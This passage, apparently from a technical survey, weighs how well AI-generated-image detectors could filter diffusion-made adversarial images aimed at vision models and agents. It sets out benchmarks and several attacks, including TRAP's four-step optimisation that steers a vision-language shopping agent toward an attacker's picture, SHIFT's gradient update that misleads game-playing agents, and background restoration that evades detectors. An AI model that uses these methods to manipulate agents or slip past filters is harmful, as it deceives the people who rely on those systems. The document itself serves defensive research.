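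A detector has to examine each file as it arrives, before the victim model resizes it. Many victim models shrink every image to a small fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Corvi and colleagues advise against resizing before detection because interpolation can erase the high-frequency traces. If the attacker or a social network has already resized the picture, some of these traces may be gone.

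## Benchmark tests: how far detectors carry over to unfamiliar images

A filter can use the traces in generated images only if its detector still recognises them in images unlike its training examples. Attackers choose the generator, the subject and the file format, so their images will often differ from those examples. Benchmarks measure how well detectors handle unfamiliar images when nobody is attacking. If a detector misses most ordinary images from a generator, it will probably also miss adversarial images from that generator, unless the attack adds traces of its own.

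### Face-forgery detectors outside their domain

A face swap is a composite of two pictures. The software blends a new face F into a background picture B using a mask M, which is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it and somewhere in between along the border:

I = M · F + (1 − M) · B

F and B usually differ in noise, sharpness and colour, and they meet at the border. Face X-ray trains a network to estimate 4 · M · (1 − M) for every pixel. This value is 1 where both pictures contribute equally and 0 where only one does, so a swapped face shows up as a bright outline. Developers can also train a border detector without any forgeries by using self-blended images, which imitate the border by blending a photograph with a slightly altered copy of itself. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reviews this technique among others.

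Identity is another cue, because after a swap the eyes, nose and mouth belong to one person but the ears, hair and head shape belong to another. However, if the same few people appear in the forged training videos, the detector may learn to recognise those people and then fail on anyone else. Researchers call this identity leakage, and newer methods such as CADDM counter it by focusing on small local artifacts.

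A wholly generated face has no blending border or second identity, so the ideal Face X-ray output is blank, as it would be for a photograph. A face-forgery detector could still respond to decoder traces if its training data included generated faces. DF40, a dataset covering forty ways to swap, re-enact or synthesise faces, provides such examples.

Pictures without a face cause a more basic problem, because many of these detectors first find the face and crop the image around it. BitMind, the company where Miyachi and Uys work, has a detector for videos of people that examines the centre of the frame if it finds no face. Other detectors return no result. Researchers can leave such files out of their scores, but a filter's operator must either block them or let them through.

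Face-forgery detectors carry over fairly well to other collections of swapped faces. Effort, one of the strongest published detectors, was developed on the FaceForensics++ videos and had an AUROC of 0.956 on Celeb-DF v2 and 0.843 on DFDC, two other collections. BitMind's detector had AUROCs of 0.9985 and 0.947 on versions of these two collections that the company had checked for overlap with its training data.

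Modern swaps are much harder to detect. On a benchmark from the identity-verification company Sumsub, fewer than half of the open-source detectors had an AUROC above 0.60. BitMind's image detector, which looks at the whole picture and not just the face, scored 0.936. Its score rose to 0.996 when the faces were sharpened with GPEN, a GAN-based tool. GPEN probably made the forgeries easier to detect by adding its own generator traces.

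### Deepfakes from social media

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Some came from social media and others from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The real images come from the same sources as the fakes. The number of generators used to make the fakes is unknown. A team of seven labelled the images, partly by tracing them to their original source, and discarded unclear cases. The benchmark includes only images with photorealistic faces, so it does not test detectors on landscapes or objects.

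The team tested three open-source image detectors, including DistilDIRE, a faster version of DIRE. Their AUROC averaged 45% lower than on the datasets their developers had used. According to Miyachi and Uys, the best open-source detector scored 0.56 on the images and the best commercial one scored 0.90. The newest score is 0.915, from BitMind's April 2026 detector. That small lead means little because BitMind tested its own product on data that had been public for a year, whereas the commercial vendors had not seen the images before their test in late 2024.

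A filter with an AUROC of 0.9 can still have a low detection rate if it has to keep false alarms rare. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, BitMind's detector had an AUROC of 0.822 but found only 24% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. However, users often submitted files because they could not judge them by eye, so the real ones may be harder to classify than ordinary uploads. A filter that mostly receives holiday photographs might do better.

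### Images from newer generators

In *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector has to cope with new kinds of pictures as well as new generators. Their detector, FusionDetect, uses two general-purpose vision models, CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on pictures without labels). They left both models unchanged, joined the models' numerical descriptions of each image into one vector, and trained only a small classifier on it. The generated training images came from just two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

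The team built OmniGen, a benchmark with 11,550 images from twelve newer generators and 1,000 photographs from the website Unsplash. FusionDetect averaged 97.4% accuracy, compared with a median of 78.2% across all the detectors and versions tested. It found 95.6% of the generated images at a false positive rate of 0.9%. Its weakest result was on Midjourney v7, where it found 77.8% of the images.

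FusionDetect's accuracy fell to 76.3% on Chameleon, a collection of realistic pictures that people shared on art and image-generation websites. This was the best score in the comparison, but the detector missed 49% of the generated images and flagged 5.8% of the real ones. The real photographs in this test also came from Unsplash, so the generated images probably explain most of the difference in accuracy. All the OmniGen prompts follow one template, which may make those images more alike and easier to recognise. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, also shows that leading methods such as AIDE, SAFE and DRCT do considerably worse on Chameleon.

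Another approach is to change the image before judging it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Known Fakes*, call their method post-hoc distribution alignment. They first train an ordinary detector on photographs and on images from one known generator, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector's internal features for 3,000 of these generated images, reduced to two dimensions, serve as a reference set. A new image then goes through three steps:

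1. If its features lie close to the reference set, the method flags it as generated.
2. Otherwise, the known generator produces a new version of the image.
3. If the features of the new version lie close to the reference set, the original counts as real. If not, the method flags it.

The third step seems backwards at first. A photograph has no generator traces, so the new version carries only those of the known generator and resembles the reference set. An image from an unknown generator already has traces, and they mix with the new ones. Wang and colleagues measure closeness by the distance to the k-th nearest reference point:

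d_k(z′) = ‖z′ − z_k‖

The threshold is set so that 95% of regenerated photographs fall within it. The third step alone should therefore flag about 5% of the photographs that reach it, even if new photographs resemble those used for calibration.

Across sixteen generators, few of them recent, the method averaged 96.7% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for the best competitor. One of the two benchmarks was GenImage, where Grommelt and colleagues found the mismatch in file formats, so part of this accuracy may come from detecting compression differences.

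Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AIGI-26*, using 126,600 images from 26 generators, all from 2025 or 2026. They matched these by topic with an equal number of real images from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, and saved everything as JPEG. Fifteen detectors, used as released, did little better than guessing. The best had an accuracy of 55.4%, and the median was 50.1%. Most labelled nearly everything as real. AIDE, for example, flagged 0.7% of the real images and only 0.1% of the generated ones. UnivFD instead flagged 45% of the real images and 51% of the generated ones.

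*GenShield* (2026) reports that AIDE averages 92.8% on AIGCDetectBenchmark, a collection from 2023, and that its own detector reaches 94.9%. The new generators are an obvious explanation for the drop, but JPEG compression may also have contributed. In Amanzadi and colleagues' tests, even light compression reduced some detectors to near chance. FusionDetect withstood compression well, but Ding and colleagues did not test it, so its accuracy on the generators of 2026 is unknown.

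### Why retraining is only a partial remedy

Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5% of their images and tested them on the rest. Median accuracy rose to 70.3%. Their own detector, MAFDNet, did best with 88.5%. It combines fixed filters for texture and colour with measurements of the Fourier spectrum. CNND, a simple design from 2020, reached 84.8%, higher than many newer methods. Current training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the detector's design.

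However, the test images came from the same 26 generators as the training images. The team also tested the retrained detectors on two other collections. On DailyBench, which has seven generators, the best accuracy fell to 69.8% and the median was 53.3%. On Treasure-37, which has 37, the best accuracy fell to 68.3% and the median was 62.4%. The table gives the share of generated images found, followed by the false positive rate.

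| Retrained detector | AIGI-26 | DailyBench | Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAFDNet | 87.3% / 10.3% | 65.3% / 25.7% | 84.0% / 47.4% |
| CNND | 86.6% / 16.9% | 83.5% / 51.2% | 80.0% / 44.0% |
| LTD | 97.8% / 23.6% | 94.0% / 90.1% | 96.3% / 63.7% |

LTD still flagged 94% of the generated images in DailyBench, but it also flagged 90% of the real ones. The false positive rate depends only on the real images, so new generators cannot be the cause. The real images in DailyBench must differ from the LAION pictures in some way that affects the detector.

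MAFDNet's results on individual generators also suggest that unfamiliar generators are only part of the problem. In DailyBench, its accuracy was 74.0% on FLUX.1 and 81.6% on Qwen-Image-2512, neither of which was in its training data. Its overall accuracy was 69.8%, so its average on the other five generators must have been lower, even though its training data included the same or closely related versions of all five.

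The way Ding and colleagues prepared their images may have affected the results. They generated the synthetic images at the required sizes but cropped and resized the real ones to match, so a retrained detector could have learned to treat signs of resizing as evidence that an image is real. This would be the same type of shortcut as the JPEG one, but the team did not test for it.

*Fleet* (2026), which introduced the Treasure collection, presents a method that lets an operator adapt a detector to new material with a few examples. With ten examples, the method detected 80.4% of the images from BAGEL, a recent generator, at a false positive rate of 1.7%. For ADM, it detected 85.7% at a false positive rate of 7.2%. But the operator has to know which generator to prepare for, and an attacker is unlikely to reveal this.

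Continual retraining has a similar limit. BitMind collects new training images through a competition in which some participants generate fakes and others submit detectors. Its November detector had an AUROC of 0.842 on images from generators missing from its training data, and later versions raised this to 0.902. The later versions may have trained on images from some of those generators, so the gain shows the benefit of fresh data more than an ability to recognise fakes from unfamiliar generators.

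### Partly edited, compressed and resized images

Attackers can edit part of an image instead of generating all of it, and partly edited images are harder to detect. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares nine methods that need no training on generated images. On Semi-Truth, a collection of photographs with AI edits, their average AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.84, with AEROBLADE at 0.67. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEROBLADE scored 0.84 on the fully generated pictures in GenImage and 0.69 on the Semi-Truth edits. The paper's own method, the best on average, fell from 0.99 to 0.87.

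By contrast, HFI, the refinement of AEROBLADE, scored 0.98 on edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.4, slightly more than on fully generated images, but only 0.61 on edits made with Kandinsky 2.2. The match between the detector's autoencoder and the attacker's generator can therefore matter more than the amount of editing.

Most images online are compressed and resized without any intent to deceive. Amanzadi and colleagues compared detectors on original, compressed and blurred copies of images. The accuracy of NPR, which looks at relationships between neighbouring pixels, fell from 74.3% to 52.3% after JPEG compression at quality 95, which most people would not notice. SSP, which examines small patches of texture, fell from 76.9% to 52.8%. FusionDetect fell only from 80.9% to 80.5%, even with much stronger compression at quality 50. This may be because its training included some compressed and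 blurred images, or because it uses broader visual features.

Other detectors fall between these extremes. On the Sumsub images, the AUROC of BitMind's detector dropped from 0.936 to 0.855 with JPEG compression and to 0.799 when the images were shrunk. MAFDNet is particularly sensitive to blur. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduced its accuracy on AIGI-26 from about 88% to 60%, and a standard deviation of two pixels brought it close to chance.

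These results complicate the argument that an attack leaves decoder traces intact. That argument applies best to detectors that rely on fine detail, and ordinary compression can make those detectors useless. FusionDetect withstands compression better, but if it relies on broader features, there is less reason to expect an attack to leave those features unchanged.

### Human review as a fallback

An operator would gain little protection against recent generators by sending doubtful images to an untrained human reviewer. In a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. At that rate, a reviewer would let through 46 of every 100 generated images. In a larger Microsoft study, *How good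 are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found that more than 12,500 people were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements.

Training may help people recognise generated faces. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports on an Australian experiment in which participants learned to look for six characteristics of generated faces, and some reached near-perfect accuracy. It is unclear how well this would work for images of other subjects or for a reviewer with only seconds per image. Kamali (2025) examined conditions that could affect people's judgements, including scene complexity, the time available and whether someone had selected the most convincing images, as an attacker can.

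Experts who research an image's origin do better. When the lead labeller for Deepfake-Eval-2024 checked 269 images a second time, the two labels differed in 9% of cases, always because one person had chosen "unknown" rather than "real" or "fake". This research takes far longer than glancing at an image, so a filter that handles many images could use it for only a few of them.

Checking the victim model's answer is often easier for a reviewer than judging whether an adversarial image was generated. If a classifier labels a picture of a pineapple as something else, anyone can see the mistake. This check works less well for face recognition, where the reviewer may know neither person, or for a vision-language agent that acts before anyone has looked.

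### From benchmark scores to adversarial images

The false positive rate is the easiest benchmark result to apply to a filter because it does not depend on the attack. The operator can measure it on the filter's own traffic, and LTD's 90% false positive rate on DailyBench is a good reason to do so. But the benchmark rates don't count harmless generated images, which a filter would also block.

Detection rates averaged across generators can be misleading because an attacker needs only one generator that works. Attacks like DiffAttack need access to the generator's internals, so they can't use closed services but can use any model with published weights. On AIGI-26, MAFDNet had its lowest average precision on two such models, ERNIE-Image (83.5%) and SANA-1.5 (83.9%). It reached 99.9% on GPT-Image-1.5, which is closed and so of little use for these attacks.

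The results on new generators may be too pessimistic for existing attacks, because DiffAttack and Adversarial Content Attack use Stable Diffusion, which appears in the training data of many detectors. But both attacks start from a photograph, while most benchmark images are generated from noise and a text prompt. Tests on edited photographs are a closer match, although none of the edits in Semi-Truth were chosen to fool a model.

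The attack may also affect the detector. FusionDetect, UnivFD and BitMind's image detector all use CLIP, and many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar model to process images. An attacker who alters an image to mislead one of these models could also shift the features that the detector relies on, even without knowing that a detector exists. The image might then look more real or more generated to the detector, and scores on ordinary images cannot predict which.

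Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reviewed published deepfake detectors in *Unmasking Synthetic Realities in Generative AI* and found that these had been tested too little against images altered to mislead them. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assume that the attacker knows about their detector but cannot query it repeatedly or see how it regenerates images. Their 96.7% is therefore a result for ordinary generated images, and it could be higher or lower for images made to attack a victim model.

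## Controlled tests: what detectors say about images that passed through a diffusion model

Benchmark images differ from photographs in many ways at once, including subject, size and file format, so a good score does not show which difference a detector responded to. A controlled test changes one thing at a time. The simplest one runs a photograph through only the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model. The copy shows the same scene at the same size, so a detector that flags the copy but not the original must be responding to changes made by the encoder and decoder.

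### Photographs copied by an autoencoder

Stable Diffusion's image-to-image mode starts from a picture that the user supplies. A strength setting between 0 and 1 determines how much noise the model adds to the picture and how many denoising steps it runs. At strength 0 it adds no noise and skips the denoising, so the prompt has no effect and the output is simply

x′ = D(E(x))

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. Forensic researchers call this laundering, because a criminal could use it to make a photograph of real abuse pass for a synthetic image.

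In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) passed 1,081 photographs of faces through the autoencoders of four Stable Diffusion versions. Their detector scores 800 randomly placed patches of each image, each 96 by 96 pixels, and averages the 600 highest scores. If the average is above zero, it labels the image synthetic. Patches this small show little of the scene, so the network has to rely mostly on fine traces in the pixels.

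The team trained the detector on photographs of faces and on faces from GANs and diffusion models, but not on laundered images. The great majority of the laundered portraits still scored above zero. However, the training set included text-generated faces from the same four Stable Diffusion versions. The experiment therefore shows that a familiar decoder's trace is enough to trigger the detector even when the picture shows a real scene, but not that an unfamiliar decoder's trace would be enough.

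Mandelli and colleagues also compared average spectra. The photographs' spectrum had no peaks, and the laundered copies' spectrum was almost the same except for the peaks that upsampling leaves. Images generated from text generally had power spread more widely across the frequencies, except those from SD-XL-turbo.

This difference suggested a remedy in two stages. A screening detector, this time trained with laundered images as well, separates photographs from everything that came out of a generator. It flagged all the laundered and text-generated portraits and 5.7% of the untouched photographs. It also flagged 99.7% of 3,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion users had shared online, which show all kinds of subjects, although its training images were all faces. A laundering detector then examines only the flagged images and separates copied photographs from text-generated pictures. Its AUROC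 was 0.994, but its accuracy at a fixed threshold depended on what had happened to the file:

| Processing before the test | Laundered photographs recognised | Text-generated images mistaken for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.9% |
| JPEG at quality 70 | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| Width and height halved | 62.2% | 1.7% |
| Width and height doubled | 98.8% | 14.0% |

An operator could use the laundering detector to let copied photographs through and block only pictures generated from text. This would reduce false alarms, but it would be risky as a safeguard against attacks. DiffAttack and Adversarial Content Attack start from a photograph and change it only partly, which corresponds to a strength between 0 and 1. Mandelli and colleagues left those intermediate strengths for later work, so nobody knows whether their detector would let such attacks through.

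Laundering also damages the traces of the camera. A classifier identified the right camera model for 96% of untouched photographs but only 39% to 57% of laundered ones. Guessing among the 28 camera models would be right about 4% of the time, so a fair amount of the camera's trace evidently survives the autoencoder, although the team likens the classifier's results to random guessing.

### Detectors trained only on photographs and their copies

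Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, ran the reverse experiment. They copied 179,257 photographs with the autoencoder of the original latent diffusion model and trained a standard network to tell the photographs from the copies. Each copy has the same subject, size and shape as its original, so the network could not learn the shortcuts that spoiled GenImage. None of the training images were produced by a denoiser.

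The table shows results for the better of two versions, which was trained with each photograph and its copy in the same batch. The last column shows results for images that the team randomly compressed, blurred, resized and recoloured.

| Test images | Classified correctly, untouched | Classified correctly, processed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and paintings | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | 99.6% | 88.1% |
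| Midjourney | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| Kandinsky | 99.6% | 68.6% |
| Playground | 99.5% | 76.4% |
| PixArt-α | 100% | 86.1% |
| Latent Consistency Model | 100% | 91.1% |

The Playground result is good evidence that the detector responds to the decoder. Playground has a fine-tuned version of the autoencoder used in training, but its denoiser has three times as many parameters. The detector from Corvi and colleagues, trained on fully generated images, detected 82% of Playground's unprocessed pictures and only 24% of the processed ones.

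The Stable Diffusion images are the closest match to an attack because a third of them are portraits that the team turned into noise, by running the denoising steps in reverse, and then regenerated. DiffAttack processes a photograph in much the same way before adding the attack. The detector missed about 13 of the 3,000 Stable Diffusion images, so even if all of those were regenerated portraits, it caught at least 98% of the portraits.

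Rajan and colleagues then replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, and trained a detector on the patterns and their copies, so it was never trained on a photograph or a fully generated picture. It detected more than 98% of the untouched images from each of the six generator families, but it also flagged 15% of real images as fake.

The method fails when the decoder is too different. FLUX.1-dev uses latents with 16 channels, while most Stable Diffusion versions use 4, and the better detector caught only 26% of FLUX.1-dev images.

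Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured how closely a detector has to match the decoder. The measurement uses DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that turns an image v into a list of numbers φ(v). If R(v) is the autoencoder copy of v, the score is

s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

As with reconstruction error, images the decoder made hardly change, so they get a high score. The score caught 94% to 100% of the images from four Stable Diffusion versions at a 5% false positive rate when computed with the generator's exact decoder, but 7% to 42% when computed with a nearly identical version of that decoder.

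Pandey trained a small classifier on 5,000 photographs and copies of them made with a single autoencoder. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 87.5% of the generated images in GenImage, which come from eight generators. A detector trained on 162,000 generated images did slightly worse. Because autoencoder copies are slightly blurry, the training set also had to include blurred photographs labelled as real. Without them, the classifier learned to treat blur as a sign of generation and flagged 13% to 40% of degraded photographs. One round of resizing and JPEG compression, or a mild blur, still lowered its detection rate by 19 to 27 percentage points.

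### From copied photographs to adversarial images

Mandelli's detector flagged copied photographs after being trained on generated images, and Rajan's detected generated images after being trained on copied photographs. These two kinds of image have little in common except the decoder, so the decoder's trace must be enough to trigger both detectors. Adversarial images made with latent diffusion come out of the same kind of decoder, so the detector should often flag them if the attacker used a familiar generator such as Stable Diffusion and didn't try to evade the detector.

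A detector that looks for decoder traces should flag the harmless copies from the Adversarial Content Attack control experiment as readily as the attack images. An operator therefore can't use the flag to tell whether an image is an attack, only that it probably passed through the decoder.

*How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) offers further support. It describes a detector that searches for a latent that the decoder turns into the suspect image, and concludes that decoders may add an "implicit watermark" to everything they produce. The detector could suit adversarial images better than AEROBLADE does, because it does not rely on the encoder alone to recover an unusual latent. If the attacker's picture is D(z + δ), the latent z + δ reproduces it, and a thorough search could find that latent.

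The prediction does not hold for every detector. Pandey also trained classifiers on generated images in the usual way, using DINOv3's final description of each image, and they flagged only 15% to 25% of copied photographs. That description mostly captures what a picture shows, which copying does not change. When trained on copies instead, the classifiers flagged 50% of copies using the final description and 98% using DINOv3's intermediate layers. Copying therefore leaves a detectable trace, but ordinary training did little to teach the classifiers to use it.

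This matters for UnivFD, FusionDetect and other detectors built on general-purpose vision models. They may well detect an AdvDiff image, which a generator creates from noise, but miss a DiffAttack image, which keeps the content of a photograph.

### Direct tests on adversarial images

Few researchers appear to have run generated-image detectors on diffusion-made adversarial images. The Adversarial Content Attack and AdvDiff papers report tests against hardened classifiers and methods that clean the input, such as DiffPure. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes a test in which people, not detectors, judged images from DiffAttack, Adversarial Content Attack and a third diffusion attack. The survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed compares attacks by success rate, transfer, number of queries, perplexity (a measure of how natural a text is) and ability to evade defences, but has no separate criterion for whether an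 image looks generated. There seems to be no published figure for the share of DiffAttack, Adversarial Content Attack or AdvDiff images that a generated-image detector flags.

One direct test does exist, in an unusual setting, and its result goes against the prediction. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, present an attack called SHIFT on agents that play video games or drive in a simulator. The attacker replaces the frame x that the agent should see with one drawn by a diffusion model. At each denoising step, the attack adjusts the false frame x̃:

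x̃ ← x̃ − Γ · ∇Q(x, π(x̃))

Here π(x̃) is the action the agent takes when it sees the false frame, Q is the agent's expected reward for that action in the true situation, and Γ sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustment moves the frame towards whatever makes the agent act badly. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the false frame may show a car that does not exist.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the DIRE reconstruction errors of real frames and of ordinary frames generated by a diffusion model. They then applied it to two versions of the attack. SHIFT-O keeps the false frames consistent with the real course of the game, while SHIFT-I shows the agent an imaginary course.

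| Frames flagged by DIRE | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion frames | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| SHIFT-O | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| SHIFT-I | 3.6% | 4.7% |

The attack was not designed to evade DIRE. The team suspects that the adjustments push the frames away from what the diffusion model would normally generate, which raises the reconstruction error to the level of real frames. But SHIFT's second adjustment could also explain the result. At every step, it makes the frame easier for an autoencoder trained on real frames to reconstruct, which may also make other detectors more likely to classify the frame as real. The test did not separate the two effects.

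The result is a serious reason to doubt DIRE and other detectors that depend on the denoiser. It is much weaker evidence about decoder traces, because SHIFT's diffusion model works directly on 84-by-84-pixel greyscale frames and has no decoder to leave them.

There is even less direct evidence for face-forgery detectors. The most relevant images come from facial privacy tools, which alter a portrait so that a recogniser cannot identify the person. Their developers mainly measure whether recognisers fail and whether the portraits look good. For example, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) reports tests on face recognition models and commercial recognition services, and *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) covers four recognisers and image quality. Nobody seems to have published how many of these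 portraits a face-forgery detector flags.

Mandelli's experiment is the best substitute, because its detector was trained only on faces and still flagged most of the laundered portraits. A face-forgery detector trained on synthesised faces may therefore flag a portrait altered with Stable Diffusion, but one that looks for blending borders, like Face X-ray, probably will not. Privacy tools differ in the kind of decoder they use. *DiffProtect* (2023) describes an early tool that generates the portrait directly through denoising steps, so a detector trained on Stable Diffusion's decoder may miss its output.

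### TRAP: a predictable case that nobody has tested

TRAP, the attack on agents that choose between images, shows what such a test could look like. Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, consider an agent that sees several pictures side by side, such as product photographs in a shop, and picks one. The attacker controls one of the pictures and cannot see inside the agent's model. The attack has four steps:

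1. CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, turns the attacker's picture into a vector e.
2. The attacker shifts e towards the vector of an appealing phrase, such as "premium quality".
3. Stable Diffusion 2.1 turns the shifted vector into a new picture in its image-to-image mode, at an initial strength of 0.5.
4. The attacker shows the new picture to the agent alongside the competing ones and repeats the process if the agent does not choose it often enough.

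The shift in step 2 minimises a loss with three parts:

L = λ₁ · LPIPS(x_adv, x) + λ₂ · (1 − cos(e_adv, e_text)) + λ₃ · ‖d_adv − d‖²

The LPIPS term keeps the new image similar to the original. The middle term moves it closer to the phrase, and the last term preserves the features d that make the original distinctive.

Kang and colleagues tested the TRAP attack on 100 pictures, which they had first made unattractive, in line-ups of four. They counted a success if the agent chose the attacker's picture in more than 25% of 100 shuffled trials, since random choice would give 25%. TRAP succeeded every time against all three vision-language models tested. This is a low threshold, but the success rate stayed high when the team raised it. Pictures from Stable Diffusion without the optimisation succeeded in only 18% to 24% of cases.

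The TRAP paper reports only one defence, adding random noise to the images, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. It does not test a generated-image detector, which should catch TRAP images easily because every pixel comes from a decoder that anyone can download. TRAP uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is version 2 with further training, and version 2's decoder is one of those Pandey used to catch 94% to 100% of generated images. A filter with this decoder would probably catch most TRAP images if it checked each file before the system joined the images together, shrank them or added noise.

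The filter would also flag the control test's unoptimised pictures, which hardly influenced the agents. In a real shop, it would flag every product photograph that a seller had tidied up with Stable Diffusion.

### When only part of the picture is generated

Even when a latent diffusion model fills in only part of a photograph, it normally decodes the whole picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports an experiment that separates the effect of the new content from the effect of the decoder. The researchers assembled pictures with and without each ingredient and ran the detector from Corvi and colleagues on them:

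| Picture | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph copied by the autoencoder, nothing added | 91% |
| Standard edit: generated object, decoded background | 89% |
| Real object, decoded background | 88% |
| Generated object, original background restored | 11% |
| Generated object from a model without a decoder | 10% |

Replacing the generated object with the real one lowered the detection rate by one percentage point, while restoring the original background lowered it by 78. The detector was flagging unintended changes to the background. The researchers attribute 97% of the spectral change in the background to the autoencoder and less than 2% to the denoiser.

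Other detectors fail in the same way. Hive, the commercial service, found 83% of the standard edits but only 10% of those with a restored background. Detection fell from 86% to 12% for Sightengine, another commercial service, and from 98% to 20% for DDA, a research detector trained on photographs and their reconstructions. B-Free did best, at 65%, but its accuracy was only 56% on edits that covered up to a fifth of the picture, which made up about three quarters of the edits. Training on restored pictures helped only partly, with a best accuracy of 75%.

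Restoring the background takes no skill, because popular editing tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can leave the area outside the selection untouched. An attacker may therefore defeat the detector without knowing it exists. Restoration suits a generated patch that hides an object, since the rest of the photograph can stay original. DiffAttack spreads its changes across the picture, so restoring a large part of it would probably weaken the attack. Adv-Diffusion makes most of its changes in the hair and background, and those changes would have to stay. Detectors might counter restoration by checking regions separately, and Ricker and colleagues suggest that AEROBLADE's reconstruction error can help locate the filled-in parts.

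### Pixel noise, prints and screens

A norm-bounded attack adds noise to a photograph without using a decoder, so it leaves no decoder traces to detect. Methods based on reconstruction error may even rate the result as more real than the original, because an autoencoder cannot easily reproduce fine random noise, which raises the error. Catching the attack would require an adversarial-input detector. Sun and colleagues tested two simple ones that look for unusual jumps between successive frames of a game. Both detected pixel noise of up to 15 steps out of 255. With a limit of one step, they missed two of the three noise attacks tested, and they missed SHIFT altogether.

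Photographing a printed or displayed picture produces a file that really came from a camera, and it blurs the fine detail where most decoder traces lie. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced a large test of this, recapturing 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, for instance by photographing them on a screen or from a projector. The images were also sent through social networks and messaging apps two to six times.

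*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that SAFE and NPR, which rely on fine detail, recognised less than 1% of the generated images in this collection after recapture or repeated sharing. DDA fell to 29.8% on the recaptured images. A simple classifier on top of MetaCLIP 2, a general-purpose vision model, did best, with an accuracy of about 72%.

The ranking leaves operators without a clearly good choice of detector. Detectors built on general-purpose models work best after recapture, when someone has photographed the image on a screen. But Pandey found that classifiers of this kind miss most copied photographs, and for the same reason they may miss attacks that edit a photograph. Detectors trained on decoder traces should find those edits in the original file but miss them after recapture. Recapture may also stop the attack from working, since many adversarial changes are easily destroyed,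 but patches designed for printing have to survive it to work.

### Harmless photographs enhanced by AI

The last difficult case is false alarms. Smartphones have begun to use generative AI for digital zoom and night photography, so a photo that its owner never edited may still be partly generated. According to *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026), such processing can invent the characters on a distant number plate, subtly change a person's face or make a QR code unreadable.

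*LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested eleven published detectors, and a variant of one of them, on 9,115 smartphone photographs from the web (only 738 for DIRE, which is slow). The share they wrongly flagged as generated depended heavily on the threshold. With thresholds fitted to images from an old GAN, several detectors flagged at most 11% of the photographs, and UnivFD flagged 0.2%. With thresholds fitted to a 2026 collection of modern generated images, those same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%, and UnivFD flagged 39%.

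Part of this comes from how Von Stryk and Keuper set the thresholds. They chose the point where each detector wrongly flags the same share of real images as it misses of generated ones. The best AUROC on the modern collection was 0.624, and a detector with that score gets roughly 40% of both groups wrong at that threshold. The highest rates are well above 40%, so some detectors evidently flag phone photographs more often than other real images.

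AI enhancement can hardly be the main cause, because most of the photographs come from older phones. Of the roughly 676,000 photographs in the full collection from phone models with a known release year, only 212 come from models released in 2021 or later. The study therefore shows that these detectors misjudge ordinary phone pictures, but not how they treat pictures from phones with generative zoom. That probably depends on how the phone applies the AI. If it runs the whole photograph through an autoencoder like Stable Diffusion's, the laundering experiments suggest that detectors of decoder traces will flag most of its pictures. If it redraws only a small area and leaves the other pixels unchanged, they will probably flag very few.

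## Robustness tests: what happens when the attacker also targets the detector

An attacker who expects a filter can make a detector-aware attack, in which one image has to pass the detector and still mislead the victim model. The images in the tests so far did not come from such attacks. Even SHIFT, which got past DIRE, did not target it. Researchers have mostly tested only whether an image can pass the detector, by slightly altering an ordinary generated image and checking whether a detector then accepts it as a photograph.

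### What the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker with full access has a copy of the detector and can calculate how each pixel affects its score. This is realistic if the operator uses a published detector without changes. An attacker without a copy can prepare the image on a similar detector and rely on transfer, meaning that the image also fools the real one. Other attackers can only submit images and observe the verdicts, and an operator can hinder them by limiting submissions or hiding the score. Papers call full access "white-box" and the other two cases "black-box", so the attackers in two black-box tests can have very different amounts of knowledge.

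*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) assumes that even a black-box attacker knows that a detector is in place and roughly how it works. Carlini and Farid do not consider a defence valid if it depends on secrecy.

Many of the tests let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range from black to white. The results often include an AUROC below 0.5, which means the detector tends to rate altered fakes as more real than photographs. At an AUROC of 0, it rates every altered fake as more real than every photograph.

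### Early attacks on detectors of GAN images

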